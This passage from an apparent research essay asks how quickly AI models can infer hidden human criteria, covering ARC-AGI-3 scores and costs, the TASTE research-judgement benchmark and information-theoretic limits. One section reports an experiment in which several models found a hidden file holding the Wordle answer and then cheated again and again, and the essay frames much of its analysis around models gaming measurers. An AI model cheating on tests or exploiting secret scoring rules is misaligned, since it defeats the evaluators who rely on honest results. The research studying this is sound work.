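More reasoning can substitute for feedback too. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum, although more reasoning didn't always help, since the model scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off. The 99.9% run cost nearly $19,000 for a set that the paper puts at 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 a game plus bonuses. An intermediary would find that expense worthwhile for a tax audit rule but probably not for one small website's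 search ranking.

Not all recent models have caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, but several smaller models from the same autumn scored below 6%. One is a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which came third in the table above. How well a model plays these games is therefore an imperfect guide to how well it infers a weighted rule from named facts.

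The games are much easier to learn from than most measurers. They respond immediately, and always in the same way to the same action, while a taxpayer may wait years for an audit that happens partly by chance. The designers also wanted people to discover the rules, usually within minutes, and made the first level of each game a tutorial, whereas the IRS has no reason to make its formula easy to learn.

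The games are harder in another respect. They exclude language, numbers and cultural symbols by design, so a model can't rely on what it has read. Someone trying to infer a tax rule can start from tax law, old court cases and published accounts of earlier formulas. ARC-AGI-3 probably understates how much good guesses would help in inferring human-made criteria, and overstates how much clever experiments would help.

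### How many games before the first exploit

Models don't always find a weakness at the first opportunity. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted ways to cheat in text-based games, so that a program could detect every use of them. In one experiment, models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier games. The secret word was in a hidden file that the models could find and read.

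Three models, GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each played 20 of these series. They often played several games, including wins and losses, before they first opened the file. After that, they almost always cheated again. Two other models, Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5, never cheated in this experiment.

Finding the file took exploration, but reusing it took no further feedback. A measurer that tracks how often models cheat could therefore see very little cheating for several games and then a sudden jump.

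The delay may not measure skill, because a model could notice the file early but decide to use it only after losing. In separate experiments, Roth and colleagues found that models generally cheated more on harder games and less when the instructions forbade it. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) found that agents consistently came across solutions planted in coding and everyday computer tasks but rarely used them. A capable system can reduce how long a secret lasts only if it acts on what it finds.

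Capability and cheating also didn't rise together across the models that Roth and colleagues ranked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 58% of the games in which it didn't cheat, and Gemma 4 won 40%, but both cheated in about 9% of series.

### Judgement that nobody has written down

Some criteria are secret because the measurer can't fully state them. An experienced researcher may see that a proposal won't work but be unable to list the features that show it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could predict such judgements. Experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals to which a researcher confidently gave clearly different scores.

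The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preference 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Guessing would give 50%, with a standard error of about five points on 92 pairs, so this result is only about two standard errors above chance. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026). Two models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it, though it scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 that month.

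One likely reason is that models lack the relevant experience. Researchers learn which ideas fail partly from projects they abandoned and never wrote up, so a model trained on published text learns mostly from ideas that worked. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares proposals from groups of AI agents with the papers researchers went on to publish. Experts judged the AI proposals that didn't match any human choice to be less feasible than the human papers the agents hadn't anticipated, so the gap doesn't seem to be only a difference in preferences.

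Experts also disagree with each other, which makes their choices less informative. If 23% of the choices in TASTE were effectively random reversals, each would provide at most

1 − (−0.77 × log₂(0.77) − 0.23 × log₂(0.23)) ≈ 0.22 bits,

and a learner would need between four and five times as many examples as it would from consistent judges. Before the discussions, researchers agreed only 53% of the time, which by the same calculation is worth less than 0.003 bits a choice. Discussion and a filter for strong confidence raised agreement to 68%, or about 0.1 bits. A measurer that trains its assessors to agree makes its decisions fairer, but it also makes their shared standard much easier to learn.

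TASTE measures how well models guess without feedback, so it doesn't show how fast they would learn with it. A model that had seen a few hundred of the experts' choices might do far better. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models pay too much attention to how well a proposal answers the question that prompted it. On 74 pairs from different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%, and the researchers think future models could close the gap. Feedback could correct a mistake like that quickly. The rubric experiments described earlier also suggest that models can learn tacit preferences, since policies discovered blind spots that nobody had written into the judge.

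### What skill cannot extract

No learner, however capable, can get more information from feedback than the feedback contains. Finding the dentists' audit threshold in the earlier example took eight well-chosen tests, and no AI system could be sure of finding it in seven. A competent statistician already chooses the best tests in a case this simple. Better experiments can save more tests when the rule is complicated and people don't know what to test.

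Better initial guesses can further reduce the feedback a learner needs. If a learner gives the true rule a probability of p before seeing any feedback, it needs roughly −log₂(p) bits of information to become convinced that the rule is true. The table applies this to an Italian accountant with 31 clients, using the earlier figure of about 0.12 bits per client-year.

| Probability given to the true rule at the start | Information needed | Client-years, at least | Years for 31 clients, at least |
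|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8 | 3 bits | 24 | 0.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 bits | 80 | 2.6 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 20 bits | 160 | 5.2 |

As before, these minimums are very optimistic, but the differences between them still matter. If the rule lasts three years and two AI advisers see the same number of audits, the one that starts with a good guess could have more than two years to use the rule, while the one that starts with a poor guess would run out of time.

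The last row also describes a learner that is confidently wrong. A measurer could exploit this by choosing at random among many equally good rules instead of the one that seems most natural to an expert. *Daydreaming* (Tsai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) infers agents' hidden instructions from the results of their tasks. It also proves that nobody can reliably recover content that never affects a result. That limit protects very little of value, because a measured party has no reason to game a criterion that doesn't affect its score.

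### An experiment that would separate the causes

No experiment described here measures how much feedback successive generations of models need in order to learn the same human-made rule. Geng and colleagues fixed the number of observations but used models that are now old. Wang and colleagues used recent models but usually let them decide how much to probe. ARC-AGI-3 counts actions, but its early scores mostly reflect failure.

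A direct test would score several generations of models against the same secret rules, written after the newest model's training data ended, and allow each model exactly 10, 30, 100 or 300 observations. It would measure whether a model could raise its score on new cases, not whether it could state the rules.

The researchers would then vary two other things. In half the runs, they would replace meaningful names such as "home office deduction" with "feature 7". If newer models lost most of their advantage, the advantage must have come from better guesses. In half of each group, the researchers would choose the observations themselves instead of letting the model choose. If the advantage disappeared there, it must have come from better experiments. If it remained after both changes, that would mean newer models learn more from the same evidence.

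The experiment should also add noise and delay, because a model that learns a perfectly consistent rule from 10 observations may still need thousands when only 2% of cases lead to an audit.
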